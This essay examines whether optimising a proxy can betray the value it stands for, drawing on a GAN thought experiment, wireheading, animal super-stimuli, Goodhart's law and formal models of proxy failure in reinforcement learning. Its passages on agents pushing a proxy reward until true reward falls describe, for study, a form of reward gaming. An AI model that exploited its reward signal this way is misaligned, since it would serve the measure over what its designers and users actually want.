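# Whether a Proxy Can Betray the Value It Stands For

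## What is the puzzle about proxies and values?

A proxy is something measurable or detectable that an agent pursues in place of what it, or whoever made it, cares about. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and engineers train machine-learning systems on numerical scores that stand in for good work. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to satisfy it is to produce the real thing. A skilled enough agent may find an easier way, and then it scores well without producing the real thing. We could describe this agent as having lost something it valued, or as finally getting exactly what it was after.

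### The generator and the discriminator

Eli Tyre put this dilemma in terms of a machine-learning design in *Eli's shortform feed*, a thread of short posts on the discussion site LessWrong. From 2016 to 2021, Tyre was an instructor and curriculum developer at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. His note is informal, a few paragraphs built on a metaphor. He recalls the early days of the COVID pandemic in it, so he wrote it in 2020 or later.

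The metaphor is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Ian Goodfellow, who proposed the design with colleagues in 2014, explains it in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. He starts with a collection of photographs, say of faces, and the aim of building an algorithm that learns the pattern of realistic faces and then makes more of them. The two networks play a game, in the formal sense of game theory. The generator, which Goodfellow compares to an artist, makes pictures. The discriminator, which he compares to an art critic, tries to tell those pictures from the real photographs. While the two are evenly matched, the surest way for the generator to win is to make pictures that look real.

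Tyre argues that if the generator becomes far more powerful than its discriminator, it wins every round. Any picture that gets past the discriminator counts as a win, whether or not it looks like a face, and Tyre says the generator then stops producing good images.

Whether the generator has lost anything depends on what counts as its value. On what can be called the target view, an agent's value is whatever it in fact optimises. The generator was optimising for fooling the discriminator and can now do so at will, so from its perspective nothing has gone wrong. Speaking as the generator, Tyre writes "I'm loving it". On the joint view, part of an agent's value can lie in the mechanism or surroundings it works with. The generator's value was good images all along, and fooling the discriminator at will only looks like achieving it, because "half of that value was encoded in your partner". The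 joint view resembles the "enactive" approach to agency, which a commenter on *Theories of Values and Theories of Agents*, another LessWrong post, sums up as the idea that agency emerges through the interaction of agent and environment.

Ordinary descriptions of GANs contain both readings. In his lecture slides *Generative Adversarial Networks*, François Fleuret defines the generator as a network whose samples fool the discriminator. In the notes to the same slide, he describes its role as producing realistic samples. Nobody has to choose between these descriptions as long as the discriminator is good at telling real samples from generated ones.

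Tyre is uneasy with both views. He calls the joint view "a little too Aristotelian". Aristotle held that a thing has a proper end and does well when it fulfils that end, and the joint view similarly seems to assign the generator a purpose that one would never find by inspecting it. His main worry is that he cannot see where to draw the line. If the discriminator holds part of the generator's value because it helped shape the generator, then natural selection would seem to hold part of human value for the same reason. Writers on evolution distinguish a fitness maximiser, which works out what will leave the most descendants and does it, from an adaptation executor, which follows drives such as hunger and lust because those drives left descendants in the past. People are much closer to adaptation executors, which is why they can use contraception without feeling that they have failed at something.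 The joint view threatens to erase this distinction and make evolution's values our true ones. It does so only if a process that shaped an agent long ago has the same status as a partner that is still shaping it, and Tyre does not argue for that.

The target view has a problem too, because it seems to endorse wireheading, which means getting a reward signal by acting on the signal itself. Tyre imagines a man who applies the target view to his own life. The man values upticks of pleasure, but his brain, designed by evolution, provides them only when he achieves eudaimonia, the Greek philosophers' word for a flourishing life. He would be much better off if he could get the pleasure some other way. Tyre offers this as a reason to hesitate over the target view, then admits that he is "kind of partial" to it himself. But moving from the generator to the man requires the extra premise that pleasure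 is what people optimise for. Someone could accept the target view, hold that people optimise for friendship or knowledge instead, and conclude that wireheading would deprive them of nearly everything they value.

Tyre does not dismiss the joint view, because an observer who saw the generator outside the GAN might be unable to tell what system it had belonged to. The observer would have to look at the particular force the generator was pushing against to see that its work had anything to do with good images. He thinks something similar may be true of people, and gives the example of the sense of community that danger and scarcity bring out. The observation is good, but it concerns how one finds out what an agent's value is and leaves open where the value is. Similarly, someone who finds a stray key cannot tell which door it opens, and the key has no use without that door, but it doesn't follow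 that the door is part of the key.

In the only reply to the note that the feed shows, Tyre himself wonders whether meditation and psychedelics remove a person's inner constraints, and whether somebody who removed enough of them might relax into being less of an agent. He says he is a lot less sure of this. This worry differs from the one about the generator, which stays as active as ever after it wins but makes bad pictures.

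### The terms, and a step counter

"Value" is the hardest of these words to define. Spencer Greenberg, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, describes an intrinsic value as something a person values for its own sake and not merely as a means. He gives money as an example of a means, and honesty as an intrinsic value for some people. The puzzle needs a similar sense, in which a value is what an agent, or whoever made or selected it, cares about for its own sake. Greenberg also thinks intrinsic values are psychological facts, so in theory analysing a person's brain could reveal them. A defender of the joint view has to deny this for at least some values, because on that view the brain holds only part of the answer.

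In a separate comment, Tyre recommends that people stop using the word "values" and say which of several things they mean. His list includes ideals that stir strong feelings, an agent's incentives in a formal game with payoffs, a ranking of possible worlds, the preferences that a person's choices reveal, experiences that a person likes for their own sake, and the goals at the root of a chain of means. The list helps with his own puzzle because a generator has values in only some of these senses. It has incentives in a formal game, and its behaviour reveals preferences of a sort, but it has no ideals, and there is little reason to think that it likes anything. So the generator values fooling the discriminator in a technical sense, but the claim that it valued good images relies on a richer sense that fits people and doesn't obviously fit generators. This favours the target view for the GAN,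 but much less for a human being, who has values in every sense on the list, often in conflict.

Some who replied to that comment wanted to keep the word. One, playing devil's advocate, pointed out that people's definitions of a term hardly ever match how they use it, so a long list of definitions doesn't show that the term refers to no single thing. Steven Byrnes replied that most writers use words to get a claim across, and that a word with so many conflicting associations needs a definition each time. The most useful suggestion here came from the commenter quetzal_rainbow, who proposed in reply to Tyre that people separate the objects that have value from the mechanism that assigns it. In a GAN, the pictures are the objects and the discriminator is the mechanism, and the joint view is easier to believe if one treats them as the same thing.

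Suppose a woman wants to be healthy and buys a watch that counts her steps. Health is her value, and the step count is a proxy for it. When she reaches ten thousand steps, the watch buzzes and she feels a little satisfaction. The buzz is an external reward signal and the satisfaction is an internal one, because both reinforce the walking.

Now her employer announces a bonus for everyone whose watch reports ten thousand steps a day. The software that checks the reports and approves the bonus is a partner mechanism, meaning a separate mechanism whose approval an agent tries to win and which thereby comes to stand in for a value. The discriminator is a partner mechanism for the generator, and researchers turned to it as a cure for bad proxies. Class slides on GANs from CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, begin with how to choose a score for a network to optimise, under the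 warning "Be careful what you wish for!" In one example, a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs is scored by the squared difference between its colours and the true ones. If a car in the photograph might equally well have been red or blue, the program does best on average by painting it a shade halfway between, which is wrong in both cases. The slides show a better score for colouring and another for sharpening blurred pictures. They then raise the possibility of a universal score for all such tasks, and the candidate is the discriminator, a classifier that separates generated pictures from real ones. In Tyre's case, the discriminator has become another proxy that a strong optimiser can satisfy in the wrong way.

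Back at her desk, the woman discovers that her watch counts finger drumming as steps, and that drumming adds steps faster than walking does. For the watch's sensor, drumming is a super-stimulus (students of animal behaviour say "supernormal stimulus"), an input that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for or, with a device, the object its makers tuned it to. If she opened the app and typed in twenty thousand, or found a setting that made the watch buzz all day, she would be wireheading. Drumming feeds a working sensor a misleading input, while typing bypasses the sensor, but the border is not sharp because some tricks in between could be described either way.

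Wireheading is possible only for an agent that can act on its own machinery. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts them with Alexei, an idealised agent who plays a game from outside it. He optimises the game but never the brain he uses to think about it, and he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. He might still stumble on a move that scores well and achieves nothing, but no move in the game can alter his brain. The woman lacks this protection because the watch, the app and her own brain are all things in the world that she can act on.

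According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Before the bonus, an employer could have learned something from the step counts about who was active. Afterwards the counts also reflect who has learned to drum. Proxy failure is a stricter notion, in which maximising the proxy eventually lowers the value it stood for. Drumming doesn't meet that definition, because it leaves the woman's health about where sitting still would have left it. Walking on a stress fracture to keep up her count would meet it, because she would be harming her health to get more steps.

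### When is it a betrayal?

To say that a proxy has betrayed a value is to say more than that the proxy was a poor measure. Three conditions have to hold:

1. There is a value distinct from the proxy.
2. The value and the proxy come apart when an agent optimises hard for the proxy.
3. The loss counts as a loss by the standard of some identified party: the agent, its designer, the process that selected it, or the whole system to which it belongs.

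Someone who collects step counts the way other people collect stamps does not meet condition 1, because she cares about the number itself. An evenly matched GAN does not meet condition 2, because the generator still fools the discriminator by making good images. People most often skip condition 3, and much of the puzzle's force comes from not naming the party.

The same event can be a betrayal for one party and a success for another. If the woman drums because she wants the bonus, her scheme has worked, and only her employer, who was paying for a healthier staff, has a complaint. If she started drumming to keep her streak going and still wants to be fit, she has a complaint too. Even a single agent can be judged by more than one standard. Another commenter on Tyre's list, cubefox, distinguishes what someone wants to be true from what they would want if they knew what it would be like. The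 woman may want the bonus today, but would have wanted the walks had she known how ten sedentary years would feel.

Whether the winning generator has failed also depends on whose standard we use. It has failed the engineer, who wanted pictures of faces and no longer gets them. By the standard of the training process, which reinforces whatever the discriminator passes, it is a complete success. The GAN as a whole has failed if its standard is good images, but that requires an explanation of what gives a pair of networks a standard, apart from the hopes of the engineer who built them.

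The two views conflict over the remaining case, the generator. On the target view, an agent's value just is what it optimises, so no proxy that it optimises can be distinct from its value. This rules out condition 1 whenever the party is the agent itself, and only other people can ever complain. It would follow that the woman who drums to save her streak has nothing to regret, unless one adds that she was also optimising for her health, but badly. Defenders of the joint view can explain her regret more directly. They agree with everyone else that the engineer has lost something, but they have to show that the generator has lost something too, and that "its" value is not just another name for the engineer's disappointment.

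## What does a super-stimulus do to an animal or a person?

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, found super-stimuli long before GANs existed. Their cases help with the puzzle because a biologist can usually say what an animal's response is for, such as getting fed or finding a mate, and can then watch what happens when something else triggers it.

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Niko Tinbergen (1948) argued that animals react innately to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignore the rest even if their senses detect it. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Red feathers are a good proxy for a rival because loose bundles of them are rare.

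### Eggs and beaks

Gulls will sit on many rounded objects besides eggs, and Tinbergen noted that the size and colour can vary very widely. In the best-known demonstrations of a super-stimulus, birds passed over their own eggs to sit on giant plaster ones. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the species in which Tinbergen reported supernormal responses to eggs of particular sizes or colours.

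His pupil Gerard Baerends studied the question at a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square or gigantic, and swapped them for real ones. Spots and colour made little difference. The gulls would not retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest, but they tried very hard to retrieve a big one with rounded corners. The colour result fits poorly with the preferences on Ross-Smith's list, but size appears in both accounts. Size is also a sensible guide for a gull, since chicks from larger eggs were in better condition in research Ross-Smith cites. Preferring big eggs does no harm as long as all the eggs come from gulls.

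The experiments on gull chicks are more famous and have a messier history. A herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half, and chicks peck at the patch to get food. Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours and in various positions. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at black than at red, though biologists came to cite the work as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen had shown the red-patched head more often than the others. He later decided that this had skewed the result, adjusted his figures, and came to describe an experiment with equal showings that he never ran. His data sheets and models eventually reached Carel ten Cate at Leiden, who published two papers about them. Ten Cate's former student Machteld (2013) reprints the abstracts.

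Ten Cate and colleagues ran Tinbergen's experiment in two ways. When they showed the red model more often than the others, as he had, the chicks did not respond most to red, and their interest in it declined disproportionately. When they showed every head equally often, the chicks responded most to red, and the order of the other heads stayed the same. Tinbergen was right to suspect that showing red more often had reduced the chicks' response to it, but his later accounts did not accurately describe what he had done.

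A red patch is an ordinary stimulus, because a real parent has one. The super-stimulus is a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that it drew the strongest pecking of anything they tried, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith did test it, using incubator-hatched chicks of the lesser black-backed gull, a related species. A card model of an adult's head drew an average of 10.41 pecks in thirty seconds, and the rod drew 20.91.

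She also gave the card head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the rate to 17.09 and red colouring raised it to 13.94 (the second increase was not statistically significant), while a longer or thinner bill hardly changed it. The four gains add up to about 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.50 more pecks that the rod received than the plain head. So the chicks seem to respond to the sum of the features, which can be high even when the object doesn't look like a parent.

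The size of the effect depends on what else a chick has seen. In a second series, Ross-Smith used models that each lacked just one feature of the rod. This time the plain head drew 20.09 pecks and the rod drew 21.95, which was not a significant difference. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks peck more in general.

It is also unclear what the rod stands in for. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but when Ross-Smith showed chicks a model of the underside of the head, the chicks pecked at it about as often as at the side view. She found some support for the idea that the rod looks like food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, and in earlier research chicks had peeped at realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. She could not rule out that the preference is just a by-product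 of the chicks' nervous system. We would have to know whether the rod replaces a parent, a worm or nothing in particular to say what a chick loses by pecking at it.

### The beetle and the bottle

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to copulate with short brown beer bottles called "stubbies". They suggested that the males were attracted to the bottles' colour and to the light reflecting off small bumps in the glass, which resembles the shine on the beetle's own pitted surface.

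After finding several male beetles on discarded beer bottles, the two entomologists placed four bottles side by side on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their results. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and they stayed until the researchers removed them. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. Rentz told Live Science (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*) that ants were dragging beetles off and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

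This is good evidence that a bottle can trigger mating behaviour and keep a male there despite serious harm to him. It is weaker evidence that the bottle is a super-stimulus, because Gwynne and Rentz set out only bottles, so their trial could not show whether a male would choose a bottle over a female. The gull chicks meet the definition more clearly, although people tell that story less often.

### Why the strongest response can lie outside nature

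Natural selection can act only on responses to things that animals actually meet, so it may not tune a chick to peck hardest at a real beak. Imagine two kinds of chick that respond identically to every beak in the colony, but one would also respond very strongly to a striped rod. Until they meet such a rod, the two do equally well and selection cannot favour either. Ross-Smith describes such preferences as hidden because they have no effect until the right stimulus appears.

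Some kinds of change are more likely to produce a super-stimulus than others. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews how animals from insects to humans respond to unfamiliar stimuli. Animals respond most to something close to what they know when a change only rearranges a fixed amount of stimulation. If the change makes the stimulation more intense, responses often keep rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. The rise usually has a limit. Ross-Smith's chicks, for example, lost interest in rods as the diameter increased to 10 millimetres.

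Other species can exploit these biases too. A common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call. On one account, these stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do, though Ross-Smith notes that this is disputed.

Learning can produce the same result within an animal's lifetime, through an effect called peak shift. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests for emotional state in animals, explains that an animal that has learned to respond to a rewarded stimulus also responds to similar ones, but less the more they differ from it. If the animal also learns that another stimulus goes unrewarded, its tendency not to respond extends to similar stimuli in the same way. In the standard account, the animal's behaviour reflects the first tendency (excitation) minus the second (inhibition).

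Suppose a trainer shows an animal discs, and gives it food for responding to size 5 but nothing for responding to size 4. With some made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| Disc size | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Inhibition | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Net response | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Excitation is highest at size 5, the rewarded size. But size 5 is next to the unrewarded size and loses 4 points to inhibition, while size 6 loses only 1. The animal therefore responds most to size 6, which the trainer never showed it. If the trainer tests only sizes 4 and 5, the animal looks perfectly trained because it strongly prefers 5. The error appears only when somebody offers a disc from outside the training set, much as people find errors in language models by searching for unusual inputs.

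The same arithmetic predicts that the shift should disappear if the trainer withholds food at size 6 as well as size 4, and inhibition around 6 mirrors inhibition around 4. The combined inhibition is then 4, 7, 8, 7 and 4, so the net response is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the peak returns to size 5. *When time matters*, a study of how learned responses generalise, attributes this prediction to the psychologist Kenneth Spence and cites an experiment in which people showed no peak shift when there were unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one.

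A super-stimulus can have a modest effect. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports a weak but apparent peak shift in bumblebees. The bees visited the rewarded stimulus about as often as an untrained one that lay beyond it, further from the unrewarded stimulus.

Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. If they are right, it matters little for the puzzle whether evolution or training produced the response, because either can leave an animal with a response that works for every stimulus it has encountered but is strongest for one it has never encountered.

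### From beetles to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to modern life in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. In The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, she argues that instincts that evolved to draw people's attention to rare necessities now harm them. Her examples of super-stimuli include sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes and diatribes about menacing enemies. She says these stimuli have helped drive obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the past century's wars.

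Barrett is proposing an explanation, and some of her examples are closer to the gull chicks than others. With the chicks, a researcher can count responses to a natural object and an artificial one, and the artificial one gets more in a direct comparison. Ross-Smith could also say which features produced the stronger response. There is some laboratory evidence of this kind for people. Ross-Smith cites research that found supernormal preferences for certain exaggerated physical features. People also show peak shift, though *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that it emerges under conditions that make it hard to use a rule. A person who works out that the bigger option is rewarded may simply follow that rule.

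Sweet food is probably the best everyday example. Sweetness varies in intensity, the kind of variation for which Ghirlanda and Enquist expect the strongest responses to novel stimuli, and a manufacturer can make a drink sweeter than most fruit. That could explain why people like the drink. Explaining obesity would take much more, because sugary drinks are also cheap, heavily advertised and sold everywhere, and researchers would have to separate the effect of the super-stimulus from the effects of these other factors.

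Pornography resembles the beetle's bottle in that an image can present the cues for sexual arousal without a partner. Showing that it is a super-stimulus would also take similar evidence. It is easy to show that pictures arouse people, but harder to show that they do so more strongly than a partner would, or that people choose them for that reason rather than for convenience.

The comparison is looser for games and engineered media. A video game may offer progress, rivalry and company at once, and a social media feed may contain almost anything, so it is hard to say which natural object either one exaggerates. The feed is still worth comparing with Tinbergen's models because its makers can arrive at it by trying many variants and keeping those that hold people's attention. Nobody designed the stubby to attract beetles, but a company can keep tuning a drink, a game or a feed as its customers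 change. People, unlike beetles, can defend themselves by warning each other, refusing to buy the biscuits or passing a law. The comparison is loosest in Barrett's remark about wars, because a speech may well exaggerate the signs of a threat, but a war also needs governments, armies and usually a dispute.

All these stimuli reach people through their senses, unlike electrical stimulation of the brain, which bypasses them.

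### What the beetle loses

A male beetle on a bottle fathers no offspring while he is there, and ants may kill him. Judged by reproduction, he is doing badly, though how badly depends on how long he stays. Gwynne told Live Science that males can make an occasional mating error without much harm because sperm takes little energy to produce, whereas reproduction demands much more of females. A few minutes on a bottle might barely reduce a male's reproduction. But reproduction is the standard by which natural selection shaped beetles, and it would take a further argument about adaptation and fitness to show that it is also the beetle's own standard.

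In their subtitle, Gwynne and Rentz write that the males "mistake stubbies for females". A beetle can make that mistake only if he takes the bottle to be a female, and he may be unable to take anything to be anything. If Tinbergen was right about sign stimuli, the male may only ever have been after something brown with the right kind of shine, and the bottle is brown and shiny. On the target view, it is then natural to say that he has found what he was looking for. A defender of the joint view can reply that in a landscape without bottles, this search reliably ended at a female. That is true, but where the search used to lead is not enough to show that the beetle is worse off by any standard of his own.

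Some animals become harder to fool with experience. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish, reared in isolation by Seitz, that would court even a silvery ball, while males with normal experience never courted any model, however accurate. Ross-Smith found that wild-reared gull chicks pecked less at flat models and more at realistic heads as they grew heavier, which she took as a sign of age. It doesn't follow that an experienced fish would look back on courting the ball as a waste of time.

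A person can compare what he did with what he cares about and see that it falls short, without a biologist or an engineer to supply the standard. Suppose a man sits down to play a game for an hour and plays until three in the morning, for the fifth night that week. He wanted to spend those evenings with his daughter, and he knows the game is why he didn't. If a super-stimulus ever clearly betrays someone's value, it does so in a case like this.

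A defender of the target view could answer that five nights of play show what the man really values, and that his regret is only talk. But suppose he then deletes the game and asks a friend to change his password. That is also behaviour, and it is aimed at stopping the play. The defender can reply that he was optimising for two things at once, like the woman who drummed to save her streak. But the man would insist that this leaves out a difference between the game and his daughter, because he would gladly lose his craving for the game but would not want to stop caring about her.

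Regret can be mistaken, since a person may feel guilty about harmless pleasures because his parents disapproved of them. Not everyone who encounters a super-stimulus regrets it, either. Another man might play the same game for as many hours, neglect nothing that matters to him, and years later remember that winter as one of the best of his life. The game may have affected both men's brains in much the same way, but only the first man has lost something by his own standard.

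## When does maximising a proxy lower the value it stood for?

Whether maximising a proxy lowers the value it stood for depends on where the agent starts, how hard it optimises and what the proxy leaves out. A gull chick that pecks at a striped rod for thirty seconds may be unharmed, so a misled response alone isn't a proxy failure.

### Four ways for a measure to stop working

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its statistical link with a goal:

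- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. The employee with the most steps probably walks a lot, but her watch probably overcounts too.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the link. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its top readings are a poor guide to the damage.
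- Causal: someone intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who raises her pupils' marks by altering them has taught them nothing.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

A super-stimulus is mainly an extremal case, since the striped rod lies far outside the range of beaks in a colony. Peak shift fits one kind of extremal failure especially well, in which the optimiser relies on a simplified rule drawn from a limited range of cases, and the rule works less well the further a case lies outside that range. A super-stimulus is also adversarial when someone with other aims designs the input, as when a drinks company adjusts a recipe to sell more.

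All four mechanisms can ruin a measure, but they don't always harm the goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with a case in which maximising the proxy remains the best policy. Suppose a firm tests job applicants, and each score is the sum of ability and random error. The two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Applicants who score 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points above average in ability. The firm will be disappointed, but it should still hire the top scorer, because anyone with a lower score would probably be less able.

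Noise does more damage when it affects some options more than others. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent chooses among five actions worth $10 each and five worth minus $20 each. Its estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five bad actions usually gets a very high estimate. According to the article, nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for this sort of failure.

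### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Researchers now have fairly exact conditions for when maximising one common kind of proxy lowers the value it stood for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an agent whose proxy covers only some of the things that matter. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses their model but argues that they chose the wrong condition for harm.

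In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. The true utility function gives each state's value and rises with every feature. The proxy utility function also rises with each feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one. Because resources are limited, a cost function determines which states are possible, and it also rises with every feature. Each feature has a lower bound. The agent moves between possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

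Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer builds the proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting level whichever two of the four features the proxy includes.

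Their first theorem explains the fall. If the agent settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one of these features were still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The argument applies only when features compete for resources and the agent can find every trade-off that raises the proxy. The woman with the step-counting watch meets both conditions only once she discovers that drumming raises her step count without the effort that fitness takes.

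Maximising a proxy can drive the features it omits to their minimum without making the final state bad. In one of Neth's examples, the sum of two features, x and y, cannot exceed 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising either one makes y as large as possible and x as small as possible, because a unit of y adds twice as much true utility as a unit of x and counts equally towards the limit. To get from the theorem to proxy failure, we need some reason to think that minimising the omitted features does harm.

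### A loss from one start and a gain from another

Neth's main example has two features that we could call happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither feature can go below 0, and a state is possible only if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature uses more of this budget than the last, so the best state divides the budget equally, with 2^x = 2^y = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. An agent that maximises the proxy drives y down to 0. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 19 for x, which raises x to about 4.25. The true utility is then also about 4.25.

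Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. The model doesn't fix the route, but a natural one is to raise happiness until the budget runs out and then give up beauty to get more:

| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Budget runs out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
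| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the value it stands for, and the agent almost reaches the best possible state. Later, giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. This still raises the proxy, because the proxy doesn't count the lost beauty.

Suppose instead that the agent starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. It ends at the same corner, where true utility is 4.25, so maximising the proxy produces a slight gain overall. If the agent takes the same kind of route as before, it will pass through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, and continuing to maximise the proxy from there will lower true utility to 4.25. But it could also move in a straight line from (2, 2) to the corner, and then true utility would rise from 4 to 4.25 without ever falling.

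Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best possible one, and here it is about 2.4 from either start. It is also the most utility worth giving up to discover the true utility function and maximise that instead. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and minus 0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

### Compactness and balance

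Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm is called Compactness. For each level of utility, there is a set of states that reach it and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if every such set is closed and bounded, which means that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. They prove that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee that, whatever incomplete proxy the agent maximises, true utility will eventually fall below any given level, as long as an unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

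Neth thinks this condition is too weak because of its final clause. His main example satisfies Compactness, yet the agent that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty cannot fall below a fixed floor. If beauty could fall to minus 10, the agent would gain less than 0.1 units of happiness by letting it fall that far, and true utility would end at about minus 5.7. The theorem is correct, but it describes what would happen if the floor were lower, and the actual floor may be high. The first reviewer on NeurIPS's review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had read the result in much the same way, summarising it as roughly the claim that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

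Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than 0, then every state the cost function allows has a utility of at least 0. These states extend downwards without end, so Compactness fails. But proxy failure can still occur. When Neth maps the utilities in his example to values between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that keeps their order, the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the agent still goes to the corner.

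He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. When it holds, an agent that maximises the proxy will miss the best state. It holds in the example, because the best state contains some beauty, but it doesn't determine whether the agent will do worse than if it had stayed where it was.

Actual Balance settles that. It holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from any start that has some beauty and is worth more than 4.25, such as (3, 3). It fails at (2, 2).

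Under the first theorem, maximising the proxy drives the feature to its minimum, and under Actual Balance, every state with the feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Together they imply proxy failure. This arguably assumes most of what it sets out to prove, but it also replaces a vague worry with a condition people can check. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. To apply Actual Balance, its members have to ask whether any number of insignificant papers could be better than the research they do now. If not, and if they would sacrifice all significance for quantity, they should expect to end up worse off.

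The second "if" matters because these results concern the long run. We cannot tell from them how soon the decline will begin, and most departments stop well before every paper is worthless. Neth leaves out strategic behaviour and mostly sets uncertainty aside. Within those limits, he offers the model to explain why value capture is often bad. Value capture is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for letting simplified metrics take over from richer values.

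### Stopping in time

If maximising a proxy raises the true value at first and lowers it later, an agent could stop before the decline. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross and trees with rewards at the ends of the branches. They generated random pairs of true and proxy reward functions, varied how closely each pair agreed, and trained agents to maximise the proxies more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail elsewhere. The decline was common in these simple settings, though most of the proxies did not produce it.

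Their explanation is geometric. The agent's possible policies, or rules for choosing actions, are points in a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward at first. Eventually it reaches a face and has to move along it, which may reduce the true reward. The agent that starts at (3, 3) in Neth's example does something similar when its budget runs out.

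Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to design a stopping rule. A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can halt training before the true reward could begin to fall. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment. It also gave up a lot of reward, because the agent stops as soon as any true reward compatible with that angle might fall, even if the actual one is still rising. The average loss ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of world. The rule no longer guarantees against a decline if the designer underestimates the angle.

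Neth suggests a less formal version, in which people stop when they notice things getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They don't have to measure true utility, but they still have to know whether it is going up or down. The effects may be slow to appear, and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a stronger remedy, in which the designer keeps changing which features the proxy includes, based on how much each matters at the time. Neth points out that a designer who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy.

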